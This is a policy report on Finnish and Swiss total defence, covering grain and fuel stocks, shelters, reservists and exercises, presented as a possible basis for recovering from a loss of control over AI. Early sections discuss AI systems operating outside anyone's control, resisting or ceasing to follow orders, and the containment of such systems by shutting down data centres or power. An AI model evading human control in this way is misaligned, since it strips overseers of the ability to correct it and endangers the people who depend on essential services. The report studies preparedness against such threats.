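# Total defence and comprehensive security as a way to recover from losing control of AI

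## What are total defence and comprehensive security, and what have they to do with AI?

Total defence is a policy under which a state prepares both its armed forces and its civilian society so that the country can keep functioning in war or grave crisis. Most of the preparation is physical: stores of grain and fuel, shelters under apartment blocks, reservists (civilians with military training whom the state can call up), companies that have agreed in advance what they will keep producing, and voluntary organisations that have rehearsed their roles. Comprehensive security is Finland's broader version, which covers any serious threat, including war. Finland and Switzerland have kept such systems since the Cold War. Sweden let much of its system lapse and is rebuilding it, and Ukraine has built much of its system while at war.

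A few researchers have recently begun to ask what a society would need after losing control of an AI system, or after switching off its own networks or power to stop one. Their main answers include food, medicines and backup power, which some European states have long stored in case of other dangers.

### Four terms and one power cut

The Swedish Armed Forces' *Total defence* gives the plainest definition. Total defence covers "all activities necessary to prepare Sweden for war", both military and civil, whether authorities, companies, organisations or private individuals carry them out. NATO's definition is looser and does not specify war as the threat. Brookings' *Why the US needs a total defense strategy based on resilience* quotes it as an official strategy with a "whole-of-society approach to protecting the nation against potential threats".

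Civil defence has a narrow and a wide meaning. The narrow one comes from the law of war. Article 61 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, as reproduced in the Irish Statute Book, lists humanitarian tasks that protect civilians from hostilities or disasters and help them recover from the immediate effects, such as warning, evacuation, running shelters, rescue, first aid and fire-fighting. *Civil defence*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that the law defines these tasks but not which organisations perform them. Sweden uses the wide meaning. Its government's *This is civil defence* includes keeping society working, securing essential goods and services, supporting the military and strengthening the will to defend the country. The wide meaning matters more for recovery, because people still need water and wages the week after they are rescued.

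Comprehensive security starts from a list of what must not stop. The Finnish Government's *Security Strategy for Society* (2025) names seven vital functions:

- leading the country
- dealing with the EU and other states
- being able to defend the country
- keeping order and safety at home
- running the economy and infrastructure, with security of supply
- the population's functional capacity, including the services people rely on
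- people's psychological resilience

Authorities, businesses, organisations and citizens together maintain these functions "in all situations". The Finnish Security Committee's *Security strategy for society Fact sheet* (2025) lists 56 strategic tasks under them, with ministries responsible for each, and names human action, technological developments and natural causes as the sources of threats. Total defence is the part of this scheme that uses the resources of the whole society to strengthen defence capability. Security of supply, the ability to secure necessary goods, services and infrastructure in serious disruptions, is the part that depends most on companies.

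A hypothetical power cut shows which tasks each term covers. Suppose the grid in a northern country fails in January and stays down for two weeks. Civil defence, in the narrow sense, includes warning residents, opening heated halls, moving patients out of a dark ward and putting out fires started by candles. (The "blackout measures" on the protocol's list refer to hiding lights from attackers.) How long the waterworks keep pumping depends on security of supply, meaning whether anyone stored diesel for the generators and whether a contract obliges a fuel company to deliver there first.

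Total defence applies if the cause is an attack, or might be. Barracks and hospitals then need the same diesel, and some of the reservists the army calls up are electricians the grid company needs, so planners must have decided beforehand who gets what. Under comprehensive security, the cause matters less at the start, because ministries, companies and organisations take on the same tasks whether ice, sabotage or a faulty software update brought down the lines. Those tasks go beyond fuel and rescue. The government has to be able to meet and make decisions, pensions have to arrive, and people have to believe what they hear on the radio.

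### Where the systems came from

Total defence and comprehensive security are mainly the policies of small states with a stronger neighbour. Finland has about 5.6 million people and a long border with Russia. Between 1939 and 1944 it fought the Soviet Union twice, while Sweden and Switzerland stayed out of the war but had to ration food and fuel as trade shrank. A small country could not count on imports or on other countries coming to its aid, and an army alone could not keep its people fed. During the Cold War, according to Brookings, Finland developed a system to mobilise the military, government, industry and citizens together if war came.

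Large states also tried parts of this. The United States set up a Federal Civil Defense Administration in 1950, taught schoolchildren to shelter under their desks and ran a national exercise in 1954. Brookings, which wants Washington to revive the idea, concedes that many of these efforts were more symbolic than practical. Public scepticism and small budgets had stalled American civil defence well before the Soviet Union fell.

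After 1991 Finland kept its system, while many of its neighbours dismantled theirs. They began rebuilding after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Sweden adopted new planning directions for civil defence in December 2015, according to the Government of Sweden's *Development of modern total defence* (2018). Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 expanded the rebuilding to its present level. The Swedish Defence Commission (2023) concluded that Sweden must base its defence on the threat from an aggressive Russia that is able and willing to fight a long war. The Government of Sweden's *Defence Resolution 2025-2030* describes the current build-up as the most substantial since the Cold War.

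So in most countries, total defence capacity has grown and shrunk with the fear of one visible enemy. That is an awkward precedent for AI, because the danger is not confined to any territory and people do not agree on when it might arrive. Finland is a partial exception. It published its first strategy for vital functions in 2003, during a quiet period, and the Finnish Government widened the approach in later editions from the state to the whole of society.

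### Losing control, and why prevention is not the whole of it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control", and in which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. This excludes a chatbot that threatens a user or a program that cheats on a test. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a broader definition, which includes any case in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. The narrower definition suits a study of recovery better, because a misbehaving chatbot does not call for national measures such as grain reserves.

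*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, if the disruption is severe enough. This matters for recovery because a country could lose control of its payment system or grid with no AI in charge afterwards, and its situation would then look much like the January power cut.

Experts disagree widely about how likely we are to lose control of AI. Some find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control would require three conditions at once: AI systems capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use those capabilities that way, and a deployment that gives them the access to do it. The report, published in February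 2026, judged that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities but not at the level required. That judgement will go out of date quickly, since the report also estimated that the length of task an AI agent can handle alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It concluded that managing the risk could require "substantial advance preparation" despite the uncertainty. Total defence is one of the few kinds of advance preparation that whole countries have tried.

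Most work on AI safety aims to prevent loss of control. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, asks what comes next if it happens anyway. People would first have to contain the system by shutting down what it runs on, which could mean data centres, networks, robots, factories or, at the extreme, the power supply. Then they would have to remove the threat, because switching everything back on too early would restore the conditions in which control was lost. Recovery could be completed only after that.

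A government might also cut the power on purpose, to shut down an AI it can't control. Gruetzemacher expects that the most drastic shutdowns would disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. He argues that preparation would mean fewer people suffer, and that leaders who know their country can get through a shutdown are more likely to order one when they should. The second argument is reasonable, but no test or case supports it, and a leader who finds a shutdown bearable may also order one on a false alarm.

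There is hardly any evidence yet on recovery from AI failures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines "resilience" as the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, and it reports little concrete evidence that any of the proposed measures works in an AI context. It draws instead on ordinary disasters, where one service's recovery can depend on another that nobody had thought to connect with it. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because damaged roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work.

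### When the rulers depend on the machine

The problem is harder in an automated autocracy, meaning a state whose unelected or entrenched rulers depend on AI for administration and coercion. Rulers have always needed clerks to keep the tax rolls, officers to pass on orders and police to carry them out. Those people could refuse. They also knew how the state worked, so when a regime fell there was usually someone left who could run the waterworks and pay the pensions. Rulers who give these jobs to AI systems no longer have to worry that staff will refuse, but over the years they also lose the staff's knowledge. If the systems then fail or stop following the rulers' orders, there may be nobody left in the ministry who knows how to do the work.

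People outside the state might be no better placed. A government with automated surveillance can break up the associations, private stores and trained groups that resistance or repair would have to start from. Few people would then know how to run the state or be able to oppose it.

This worry is an inference, not based on any observed case. The closest support for it is what Gruetzemacher calls "slow capture", a gradual loss of control over years as critical sectors come to depend on AI, human skills decline and oversight weakens. This could happen in a democracy too, but there the skills would mostly fade through neglect, whereas an autocrat has a reason to remove them. Gruetzemacher also argues that a recovery which restores infrastructure but concentrates power would be inadequate. An autocracy might recover in that way. The Finnish Security Committee lists democracy, the rule of law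 and openness among the general principles of the Finnish model, and it is an open question how much of the method would work in a state without them.

### Four tests

Governments built the four national systems to cope with war and supply failure. The Swedish Armed Forces' worst case in *The strategic environment planning assumptions for Swedish total defence* is an armed attack on Sweden and its allies. An invading army comes from outside and its enemies can usually locate it, whereas a failed AI system may already be running inside the hospital and the power company, and the people repairing the damage may be relying on it. The idea that total defence would help after a loss of control over AI is therefore an inference to be tested, however well the shelters and stockpiles have served their original purpose.

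Independent human capacity has to carry over, meaning people, goods and organisations that can act without the failed AI system. Four questions, chosen for this report, test for it. No government or researcher named above uses them as a set.

1. Does it work without the failed system? A fuel depot whose pumps and stock records depend on a cloud service is useless in a network shutdown, even with full tanks.
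2. Is it spread over many holders? An attacker can seize a single central store, a ruler can close it, and one bad entry in its records can mislead everyone who relies on it.
3. Do humans command it? Some identifiable person must have the authority to release the grain or call out the reservists, and those who receive the order need a way of knowing that a human gave it.
4. Has it been practised? People who have never pumped water by hand or worked from a paper list will learn slowly in the dark.

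Passing one test can make another harder to pass. Spreading stocks over thousands of households makes them hard to seize, but also hard for anyone to command. A dictator's guard regiment might do well on command and practice but fail on spread, because it answers to one man. The tests also don't measure quantity. Two days' food in every kitchen could pass all four tests but would run out after two days of a two-week power cut.

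## How does Finland keep its society working in a crisis?

Finland prepares for a crisis mostly by giving extra duties to people who already do the work. A town's waterworks must keep supplying water during a blackout or a war, and the same ministry keeps overseeing it. The Finnish Government calls the arrangements and laws of normal times the basis of comprehensive security. One advantage is that the engineers already know their equipment. The drawback is that no single office runs everything, so much of Finnish preparedness consists of getting different ministries and companies to plan together.

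### Who does what

Planners use the seven vital functions as a checklist for this work. The Security Committee's *Vital functions of Society* defines each of them, some very broadly. Functional capacity of the population means keeping basic services going well enough that people can cope on their own. Psychological resilience is the ability to bear the stress of a crisis and recover from it. The committee stresses that the functions depend heavily on one another. A minister can't ration diesel without reliable figures on it, and a hospital that has diesel can't treat many patients without nurses.

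The January 2025 strategy is the fifth update of the concept. In it, the Finnish Government added response, meaning what people do once a threat has become real, as a theme that earlier editions had treated only lightly. The last of the strategy's 56 tasks is recovery, which the government places under psychological resilience. The strategy brings together duties that already exist in laws, contracts and voluntary work, and creates no new ones. Each year, the country's leaders receive a Security Report for Society on how well everyone is carrying out these duties.

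The Security Committee, a standing group made up mainly of senior officials, prepared the strategy and advises the ministries but has no power to command them or anyone else. The authority responsible for a matter in normal times also takes the lead in a crisis. The Emergency Powers Act requires authorities to plan in advance, and each ministry directs and supervises that work in its own field. For supplies, authorities are guided by a decision the Finnish cabinet issued in October 2024 (Valtioneuvosto, 2024), which does not bind them as a law would.

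Much of what needs protecting belongs to companies, some of them foreign-owned. These companies plan with the state through a single agency, the National Emergency Supply Agency (Huoltovarmuuskeskus). Its *New law supports the strengthening and financial base of security of supply* (2026) describes the two main kinds of group it runs, sectors and pools. Sectors assess how well a broad field, such as food supply, could cope. Pools do the detailed planning for an industry. In each pool, companies, authorities and voluntary organisations write a general preparedness plan for the industry and help each member company with its own. The agency then combines the industries' plans into a single overview.

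A government-appointed council also brings the state and companies together. Its 26 members come from the state administration, private companies and civil society, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Vuosikatsaus 2024*. Its chair, Topi Manner, is also chief executive of the telecoms company Elisa. In the agency's *Annual Review and Sustainability Report 2025*, he describes much of the companies' work as voluntary and says security of supply ultimately rests on trust.

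Companies have their own reason to take part, since a firm that stops delivering loses customers. But a firm prepares for the risks to its own business, and the country may need more than that. The Finnish government admits that markets and contracts sometimes fail to produce enough preparedness. It therefore insists that the state keep majority ownership and control of the operators of the national power grid and the gas transmission network.

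### Grain, fuel and medicines

Finns historically stored grain in crown and parish granaries, but crop failures still led to severe famines in the 1690s and 1860s. Today the country relies on four kinds of stock for its security of supply.

| Kind of stock | Who holds it | Typical contents | What releases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State emergency stocks | The supply agency | Grain, seed, protein feed, some fuel | A government decision |
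| Compulsory stocks | Companies, by law | Fuel, medicines | Permission to go below the required level |
| Security stocks | Companies, by agreement with the state | Medicines and their ingredients | The terms of the agreement |
| Commercial stocks | Companies, for their own trade | Whatever they sell or process | The company's own decision |

The National Emergency Supply Agency buys oats, wheat, barley and rye for the state's stock and stores them in secure facilities around the country. It replaces the oldest grain first, as an agency official explains in an article reproduced in News Sniffer's *Finland is ready for the next crisis, with stockpiled food*. The agency looks after the stock, but only the government can decide to use it. The best-documented recent use was in the spring of 2022, when farmers were short of seed after a poor harvest the year before. According to the National Emergency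 Supply Agency (2022), the government released about 8,500 tonnes of barley, oats and spring wheat for sowing, which helped barley growing in particular.

The size of Finland's grain stockpile has been disputed. The long-standing minimum was six months of average human consumption. In December 2022 the National Emergency Supply Agency set out to buy another two and a half months' worth, for a total of about eight and a half months, which officials and politicians usually round up to nine. The purchase was 64% oats and 36% wheat, according to the agency's *Procurement of additional grain for emergency stockpiles completed*. The Finnish news service MTV Uutiset later reported that the agency's head, Janne Känkänen, had warned that the agency would have to shrink the stock unless it got more funding. The economy minister, Wille Rydman, told parliament that the minimum was back at six months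 and could go up again if necessary. He dated the earlier increase to the Covid-19 pandemic, but the agency didn't announce its extra purchase until December 2022.

The October 2024 decision also sets a minimum of six months, so the actual stock may be larger. Governments issue these decisions every five years, and this is the latest (Huoltovarmuuskeskus, 2024). Some pages, including the official's article, still give nine months.

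A six-month supply of grain would last only about 65 days if people had nothing else to eat. Suppose that a Finn eats about 80 kilograms of flour, flakes and other grain products a year, which is a realistic round figure. Half a year's supply is then 40 kilograms per person. For 5.6 million people, that is about 225,000 tonnes, or up to 280,000 tonnes of whole grain if a fifth is lost in milling. Each person would get some 220 grams a day for 182 days, roughly a third of the energy an adult needs. The rest would have to come from farms, dairies and fishing boats that keep working. That is plausible in many crises, since Finland produces around 80% of its own food, according to Raivaaja's *Finland is ready for the next crisis, with stockpiled food*.

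State grain has to be milled, baked and delivered before people can eat it. A bakery in Kuopio that receives the grain still needs a mill, electricity, yeast, a lorry with fuel and a driver who hasn't been called up, and people won't get bread if any one of these is missing. The Finnish government (Valtioneuvosto) rejects large-scale storage of finished food as unrealistic, because the food takes up too much room and doesn't keep. It wants instead to protect the factories, warehouses and shops, and to develop other ways of distributing food if the shops can't.

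A different rule covers fuel. The cabinet wants reserves to hold at least five months of the energy the country would need in a crisis, including energy for power and heating plants, transport, the military, and the police and rescue services. The agency manages the state's share and companies hold the compulsory share, up to 30% of which can be oil stored abroad. Oil and coal are useful here because they keep well in storage. But Finland is moving its heating and transport to electricity, and nearly every form of heat production already depends on it. The cabinet therefore also wants officials to find out whether parts of the grid could run as separate islands while engineers restore power to the rest. In September 2026 the agency announced a reserve of power stations that had left the electricity market, for use only in serious crises.

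The law requires companies to hold reserves of medicines, and the state compensates them for part of the cost. A bill meant to take effect on 1 January 2027 would let companies ask the Finnish Medicines Agency for permission to hold smaller reserves when consumption has fallen sharply. The state can also agree to pay for further security stocks, within the limits of its budget. In December 2024, the government extended the list of medicines that these agreements may cover (Valtioneuvosto, 2024).

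### What changed on 1 April 2026

The new Security of Supply Act changed the supply agency's legal status and source of funding. The agency had been a public body with its own board, which fitted poorly with the public powers it exercised. It is now an ordinary government agency led by a director general, and its staff are public-service employees. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment still supervises it, while a new steering group gives the other ministries a say.

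The state budget now pays the running costs of the National Emergency Supply Agency. A separate National Emergency Supply Fund, financed by a stockpile fee, continues to pay for the measures themselves. Until 2026 the fee fell mainly on fossil fuels, so the fund stood to lose income as people burned less of them. According to the agency, the fee will now fall mainly on electricity consumption and will be higher.

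That should make arguments like the one over grain less frequent, although someone must still decide whether the money goes to grain, cables or power stations. In the annual review, Manner warns that the change must not weaken the companies' voluntary work, which he counts among the system's strengths. A firm may be less willing to reveal its weak points to an authority than to a partner. There is no sign of this yet, but the law is only six months old.

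### Reservists, shelters and kitchen cupboards

Finland conscripts men from the age of 18 and trains them for between five and a half and eleven and a half months. Women can volunteer. After training, conscripts join the reserve, which Finland has kept large while many European armies turned professional. Its wartime strength is usually given as about 280,000, which is the force the military has planned for, with posts and equipment. The total reserve is usually given as about 870,000, but that includes people who did their service twenty years ago and have hardly trained since.

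Ordinary soldiers used to leave the reserve at 50, and officers and non-commissioned officers at 60. In 2025 the government proposed raising the age limit to 65 for everyone from the start of 2026, which it expected to bring the reserve to about a million by 2031. Older reservists can guard depots or drive lorries, but many will be busy in senior civilian jobs. Employers can ask the Defence Forces in peacetime to exempt workers they can't spare, such as a grid company's electricians.

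Voluntary organisations also train people. The National Defence Training Association runs courses in military skills and everyday preparedness for reservists and civilians. The Finnish Red Cross coordinates a voluntary rescue service, whose members search for missing people and help after accidents. Because they do this work outside national crises too, they get more real practice than most reservists.

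Surveys suggest that Finns are willing to defend the country. A government advisory board regularly asks whether Finns should take up arms if attacked, even if the outcome looks uncertain, and around four in five have said yes since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The question is about armed attack by another country, so it is hard to infer from the answers how many people would turn up to carry water after a computer failure with no apparent enemy.

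Finland has about 50,500 civil defence shelters, with room for some 4.8 million people, or roughly 86% of the population. Builders must by law include a shelter in larger buildings, so most are reinforced concrete rooms under blocks of flats and offices. The buildings' owners maintain them. In peacetime the shelters hold bicycles, storage cages or sports equipment, but owners must be able to clear them and make them ready within 72 hours.

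In the first days of a crisis, much depends on households. Authorities and voluntary organisations advise people to be able to manage for 72 hours without help, with water, food, medicine, a torch and a battery radio at home. According to the Finnish Government (Valtioneuvosto), if most households can look after themselves, the authorities are free to work on the fault. It also says that fishing, hunting and picking berries and mushrooms strengthen preparedness. In 2024 it promised to develop the content of the advice, but Mediafax's *Finlanda se pregătește pentru ce e mai rău* still reported a minimum of 72 hours in September 2026. Three days' supplies are enough for most storms but not for a two-week power cut.

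### Two thousand people in a cave

In September 2026 Finland tested one of its biggest shelters with people inside. Burrows (2026), in *With a wary eye on Russia, Finland runs Europe's largest civil defense*, reported that more than 2,000 people, including volunteers and students, took part in the exercise, Shelter 2026, in the city of Kuopio. In the scenario, cyberattacks had disrupted the city's power and water, and Russian missile strikes threatened. Conscripts in protective suits measured radiation at the shelter, a cave cut into rock and normally used as a sports hall. Zoria (2026), in *Finland ran Europe's largest civil defense drill since World War II*, notes that nobody had ever used the shelter for its wartime purpose.

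Népszava's *Európa legnagyobb polgári védelmi gyakorlatát tartotta Finnország egy sziklába vájt óvóhelyen*, drawing on reports by the Finnish broadcaster Yle, describes a civil defence exercise in a Finnish shelter cut into rock. Three educational institutions received the alarm at 11.30 on 2 September, and their students had half an hour to reach the shelter. Staff bolted the doors behind them. Partitions divided the hall into rooms for about 200 people each. There weren't enough beds, so people rested in shifts, and everyone shared 60 dry toilets. The internet connection was poor, and after an hour the air was stuffy.

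Antti Haataja, the regional rescue service's head of preparedness, said the move underground was calm and quicker than he had expected. He added that in a real emergency the people inside would also have to work, and someone would have to empty the toilets.

The cave is meant to hold 7,000 people. If the air was heavy and the beds too few with less than a third of that number, a full shelter would be much worse, at least with the equipment used that day. Exercises can reveal problems like these, which are hard to see in a written plan. But the participants were mostly students, who can walk quickly and sleep on narrow beds, while a neighbourhood taking shelter on a winter night would include wheelchair users, babies and dogs.

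Asko Muhonen, the former colonel who organised the exercise, argued that getting under cover fast matters more than whether the shelter could withstand a nuclear blast. He drew this lesson from Ukraine, where people sometimes have only minutes to reach cover. It fits poorly with the rule that gives owners three days to clear bicycles and other stored items out of their shelters.

### An exercise about food

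TIETO26 brought together over 180 organisations and more than 750 people to practise keeping Finland supplied with food in a long crisis that escalates towards war. Huoltovarmuuskeskus' *TIETO26-valmiusharjoitus testaa yritysten ja viranomaisten kykyä varmistaa elintarvikehuolto eskaloituvassa konfliktissa* (2026) describes the exercise's design. Training began in March, and the joint exercise ran from 29 September to 1 October.

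The participants included farms, food manufacturers, retailers and distributors, and the telecoms, energy, water and logistics companies that the food industry depends on. The Food Authority, the national cyber security centre, the police and the Defence Forces also took part. The organisers gave them a fictional series of cyberattacks, false information and other disruptions, and the companies had to find ways to keep delivering. The digital infrastructure pool did the practical work of running the exercise.

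The Defence Forces started the exercise in the 1970s, and the agency now holds it every two years. Holding it regularly matters more than the size of any one exercise, because staff change jobs and a contact list from four years ago is mostly wrong.

TIETO26 ended only on 1 October, so its lessons are not yet known. The agency had reason to choose food, because its study of cyber maturity, meaning how well companies manage digital risks, had found critical food companies below the average of the industries it compared. So although Finland guards its grain stocks carefully, the digital systems that help get food from those stocks to shops are weaker. An exercise can reveal weaknesses in these systems, which the companies themselves then have to fix.

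### How much has Finland tested?

A sceptic could object that the system's reputation rests on plans, since Finland hasn't fought a war since the 1940s and nobody has seen the whole system work under attack. Outsiders also find it hard to check, because the Finnish government wants to keep details of critical sites out of open databases, with good reason, as attackers could use them. But citizens then have to take a good deal on trust, and companies and households can't prepare for weaknesses that officials can't discuss. MTV Uutiset reported that when Känkänen spoke publicly about the shrinking grain stock, an opposition member of parliament accused the prime minister of snapping at him and forbidding talk of the matter.

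The Covid-19 pandemic came closest to testing the whole country. In March 2020 the government declared a state of emergency, and Finland could send stored masks and other protective equipment to its hospitals while other countries were scrambling to buy them. The stockpile gave the country some time, as intended. Weeks later, the supply agency had to buy in a panicking market and bought masks from China that turned out to be unfit for hospital use. Its chief executive resigned. The Finnish Government concluded in its 2025 strategy that the pandemic and other disruptions had shown the comprehensive security concept to be a solid foundation, with areas for improvement. The government was judging its own work, but the country's experience with masks supports both parts of that conclusion.

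The pandemic tested only part of the system, however. It developed over weeks, and electricity, payment cards and phone networks kept working throughout. Offices and schools moved more of their work onto computers. A country that coped well in those conditions has shown that it can obtain and share out scarce goods, but not that it can do so without working computers and networks.

Smaller incidents provide a little more evidence. According to the chair of the supply council, companies and authorities responded quickly when undersea cables were damaged, and repairs began soon afterwards. In the Kuopio region, heavy snow and storms are still the most common threats to the grid, the head of the local energy company told reporters during the shelter exercise. Crews there repair lines every winter, which gives them practice at restoring service, though not against an attacker who would deliberately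 break the lines again. On balance, the objection holds for war and for a long failure of digital systems, but it is too strong for shortages, storms and single broken cables, which Finns have handled repeatedly.

### Finland on the four tests

*Does it work without the failed system?* The physical core does, since grain and dry toilets don't need computers. Moving and milling the grain is less certain, because waterworks, fuel stations and food companies all rely on data networks, and the agency's head writes that society depends more and more on AI and automated systems. The cabinet asks for backup connections and substitute procedures, and considers the case in which Finland itself has to restrict international data traffic. This shows that officials have thought about the problem, but not what a shop manager would do if the till wouldn't open.

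Finland does well at spreading its preparations over many holders. Tens of thousands of building owners look after shelters, many companies hold fuel and medicines, and each household keeps its own water and tinned food. The state grain reserve is a partial exception. It is stored in many places, but one agency keeps the records and the government decides when to release it, so an error or a bad decision at the top could affect all of it.

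*Do humans command it?* On paper, the lines of authority are clear. The government releases the grain, each ministry answers for its field, and the authority that leads in normal times also leads in a crisis. It is less clear how a depot manager would know that a release order came from a minister if phones and e-mail were unreliable. The pools may help more than any formal rule, because people who have attended the same planning meetings for years recognise each other's voices, and some live close enough to drive over and ask.

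Finland has practised for a crisis unevenly. Companies have the TIETO exercises every two years, line crews get practice every winter, and conscripts train for months. Yet the shelter in Kuopio had stood for decades before anyone slept there as they would in a war. The exercises' short length is a bigger problem than their frequency. The grain target covers six months, whereas Shelter 2026 lasted two days and the joint phase of TIETO26 lasted three. Working from paper lists for three days is an inconvenience, but by the fifth week people would be tired, some would be ill, and the lists would be full of corrections.

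## What does Switzerland gain by making shelters and service compulsory?

Switzerland has taken legal duty further than Finland, which also conscripts men and makes builders provide shelters. Swiss men must serve or pay a tax, developers must provide shelter places or pay a fee, and companies that import rice or diesel must store some of it. Most of these duties date from the Cold War. They have given the country an underground shelter place for nearly every resident and several months of fuel, although no foreign army has invaded since Napoleon's time.

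### Soldiers with other jobs

Under the militia principle, citizens carry out public tasks alongside their jobs. The principle applies to the army and to civil protection, an unarmed service that looks after shelters and helps in disasters. By custom, it also applies to many village councils and fire brigades. The army has only a small professional core, and part-time officers train most of the soldiers. A bank clerk, for example, may command a hundred people for a few weeks each year.

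A recruit usually does 18 weeks of basic training, then returns for refresher courses of about three weeks until he has served 245 days. He keeps his uniform and normally his rifle at home, and must pass a yearly shooting test. In 2007 the government decided to take back the ammunition soldiers also kept at home. After a disaster, a soldier's civilian skills would probably be more useful than his rifle. The Swiss government counts this know-how among the advantages of the militia in its defence guidelines (Bundesrat, 2026).

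Men who object to military service for reasons of conscience can do civilian service instead, for example in care homes or nature reserves. Some of those unfit for the army serve in civil protection, and most of the rest pay a tax of 3% of their income. The shares below come from Swissinfo's *Swiss militia facing shortage of recruits*, which reported the army's 2025 census.

| Service | Share of 30-year-olds liable to serve | Size |
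|---|---|---|
| Army | 35% | 147,017 in March 2026, for about 100,000 posts |
| Civilian service | 14% | 7,211 people admitted in 2025 |
| Civil protection | 13% | About 57,000 in January 2025, for 72,000 posts |
| None, for medical or other reasons | 37% | |

Women can volunteer, but few do, so only about a third of all Swiss citizens of that age serve in any form.

The army needs about 140,000 people on its lists to fill 100,000 posts, which is why it looks overstaffed in the table. Some people can't come when called up, often because they do civilian work that security or supply depends on. According to Watson's *Der Bestand der Armee sinkt*, the total will probably fall below 130,000 by 2030, when the last soldiers with a twelve-year duty have left. Nearly 12,000 people a year already leave early, many of them for civilian service.

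Equipment is an even tighter limit. The Bundesrat calls the force essentially a training army and admits that it could fully equip only four of its 17 infantry battalions. Of its eight rescue and engineer battalions, which a town would ask for first in a flood or blackout, it could equip only one rescue battalion and one engineer battalion. High-readiness militia units are supposed to assemble within 24 to 96 hours, but many other units would have to share vehicles and tools.

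Civil protection has the opposite problem of too few people. It recruits about 4,500 a year. *BZG-Revision (Alimentierung Teil 1)* (2026), from the Federal Office for Civil Protection (BABS), forecasts that at this rate it will have about 50,000 people by 2030. From January 2027, Switzerland's 26 cantons, or states, can fill their gaps with people from cantons that have a surplus. If that isn't enough, the authorities can order men in civilian service to do part of their time in civil protection. The government approved the detailed rules in October 2026, according to BABS's *Verbesserung der Zivilschutzbestände* (2026).

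### Two votes on who should serve

On 30 November 2025 the Swiss voted on the citizen-service initiative, which would have extended compulsory service to every Swiss citizen, including women. Each would have had to serve the community and the environment in the army, in civil protection or elsewhere. Supporters argued that the present system leaves most citizens out, and that shared service would bring together people who otherwise never meet and train more people to help in a flood or a pandemic.

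In its message to parliament, the Bundesrat (2024) replied that compulsory service should keep to its purpose of staffing the army and civil protection. Other opponents pointed to the cost for employers and the unpaid care work that women already do. About 84% of voters and every canton rejected the proposal.

In 2013, 73% of voters had rejected a proposal to abolish conscription, so they had not turned against the duty itself. Both votes left it roughly as it was. Keeping an old obligation seems to be much easier in Switzerland than introducing a new one, so other countries may find it hard to build such a system from scratch.

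Switzerland tightened the existing duty in June 2026. The law had let a man leave the army for civilian service if he agreed to serve one and a half times the army days he still owed, so a soldier with 40 days left had to serve only 60. The Federal Council's *Amendment to the Civilian Service Act* explains that the change is aimed at people who switch late for this reason, and that it sets a minimum of 150 days. The change also applies the factor of one and a half to officers and non-commissioned officers, one of six measures listed in SRF's *Der Wechsel vom Militär in den Zivildienst wird erschwert*.

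This time 52.5% voted yes. According to a survey by the polling institute gfs.bern (2026), even some people who did not vote yes wanted to secure the army's long-term strength, while opponents stressed freedom of conscience and doubted that stricter rules would help the army. The result is weak evidence that people are willing to serve. Urs Bieri, a political scientist at the same institute, told SRF that people who don't quite know what a proposal is about tend to vote yes, and that another vote on the same day had overshadowed this one. Most voters were also women, or men past the age of service, who could vote to strengthen the army without having to join it. Among men who do have to serve, admissions to civilian service reached a record 7,211 in 2025, according to blue News' *Die Schweiz verschärft den Zivildienst*.

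Ten days after the vote, the government proposed merging civil protection and civilian service into a single disaster service. It would have 72,000 posts and 96,000 people on its lists. Only men would have to serve, and they could not freely choose between it and the army. Civiva, the civilian-service association, objects that care homes and other institutions would lose much of the help they get now. The plan needs a constitutional amendment, which requires another national vote, so it could start in 2031 or 2032 at the earliest, according to Cash's *Bundesrat setzt erste Marksteine für neue Sicherheitsdienstpflicht*.

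### A place underground

The shelter duty goes back to a law of 1962, which, according to Le News' *Swiss government wants to invest in bomb shelters* (2024), required one square metre of shelter for each resident. In its present form it works like this:

1. The authorities check whether a municipality has enough places for its permanent residents.
2. If it doesn't, anyone who puts up a large residential building has to include a shelter. The usual threshold is 38 rooms, which corresponds to 25 places.
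3. A developer who doesn't build one pays 1,400 francs for each place, or 35,000 francs for 25 places.
4. Where places are still lacking, the municipality must build a public shelter, and can spend the fees on it.
5. The owner pays for upkeep, keeps the shelter clean and accessible, and may not alter the concrete shell, the blast doors or the ventilation. Inspectors come at least once every ten years.
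6. Cantons and municipalities plan who would go where. They rarely publish the plans, because people keep moving house, and would announce the places when the security situation required it. Owners must be able to make a shelter ready within five days, two more than in Finland.

swissfederalism.ch's *New brochure on population shelters* gives the threshold, and the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Shelters for the population* contains most of the rest.

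The inspections find real faults. In the village of Bercher, a team checked a shelter under a block of flats and found a door that wouldn't budge and an escape tunnel that ended in a deep manhole with no ladder. The head of the team declared the shelter unusable. VOA's *Switzerland plans revamp of Cold War-era nuclear bunker network* reports that the owner would get a year to repair it or have to pay about 900 dollars for each resident's place in a public shelter. Because inspections are ten years apart, a fault like the stuck door can last for years before an official finds it.

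Switzerland now has about 370,000 shelters with around nine million places, according to The Swiss Times' *Babs Informs with New Brochure About Safe Spaces*. That is roughly one place per resident, but the places are unevenly distributed. Some tourist resorts have more places than residents, while some inner cities and outlying areas have too few. Most of the rooms date from the Cold War and now serve as wine cellars, hobby rooms or storage, according to *Shelters* (Auf der Maur, 2022). The law allows these uses, which give owners a reason to keep the rooms dry.

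Engineers designed the shelters to protect people in war from nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and from conventional bombs that land nearby. A reinforced concrete shell protects against the blast, an emergency exit or tunnel lets people out if the building above collapses, and a ventilation unit draws air through a gas filter. People can also use the shelters after a disaster. They could technically stay inside for weeks, but the Federal Office for Civil Protection plans for repeated stays of a few hours to a few days.

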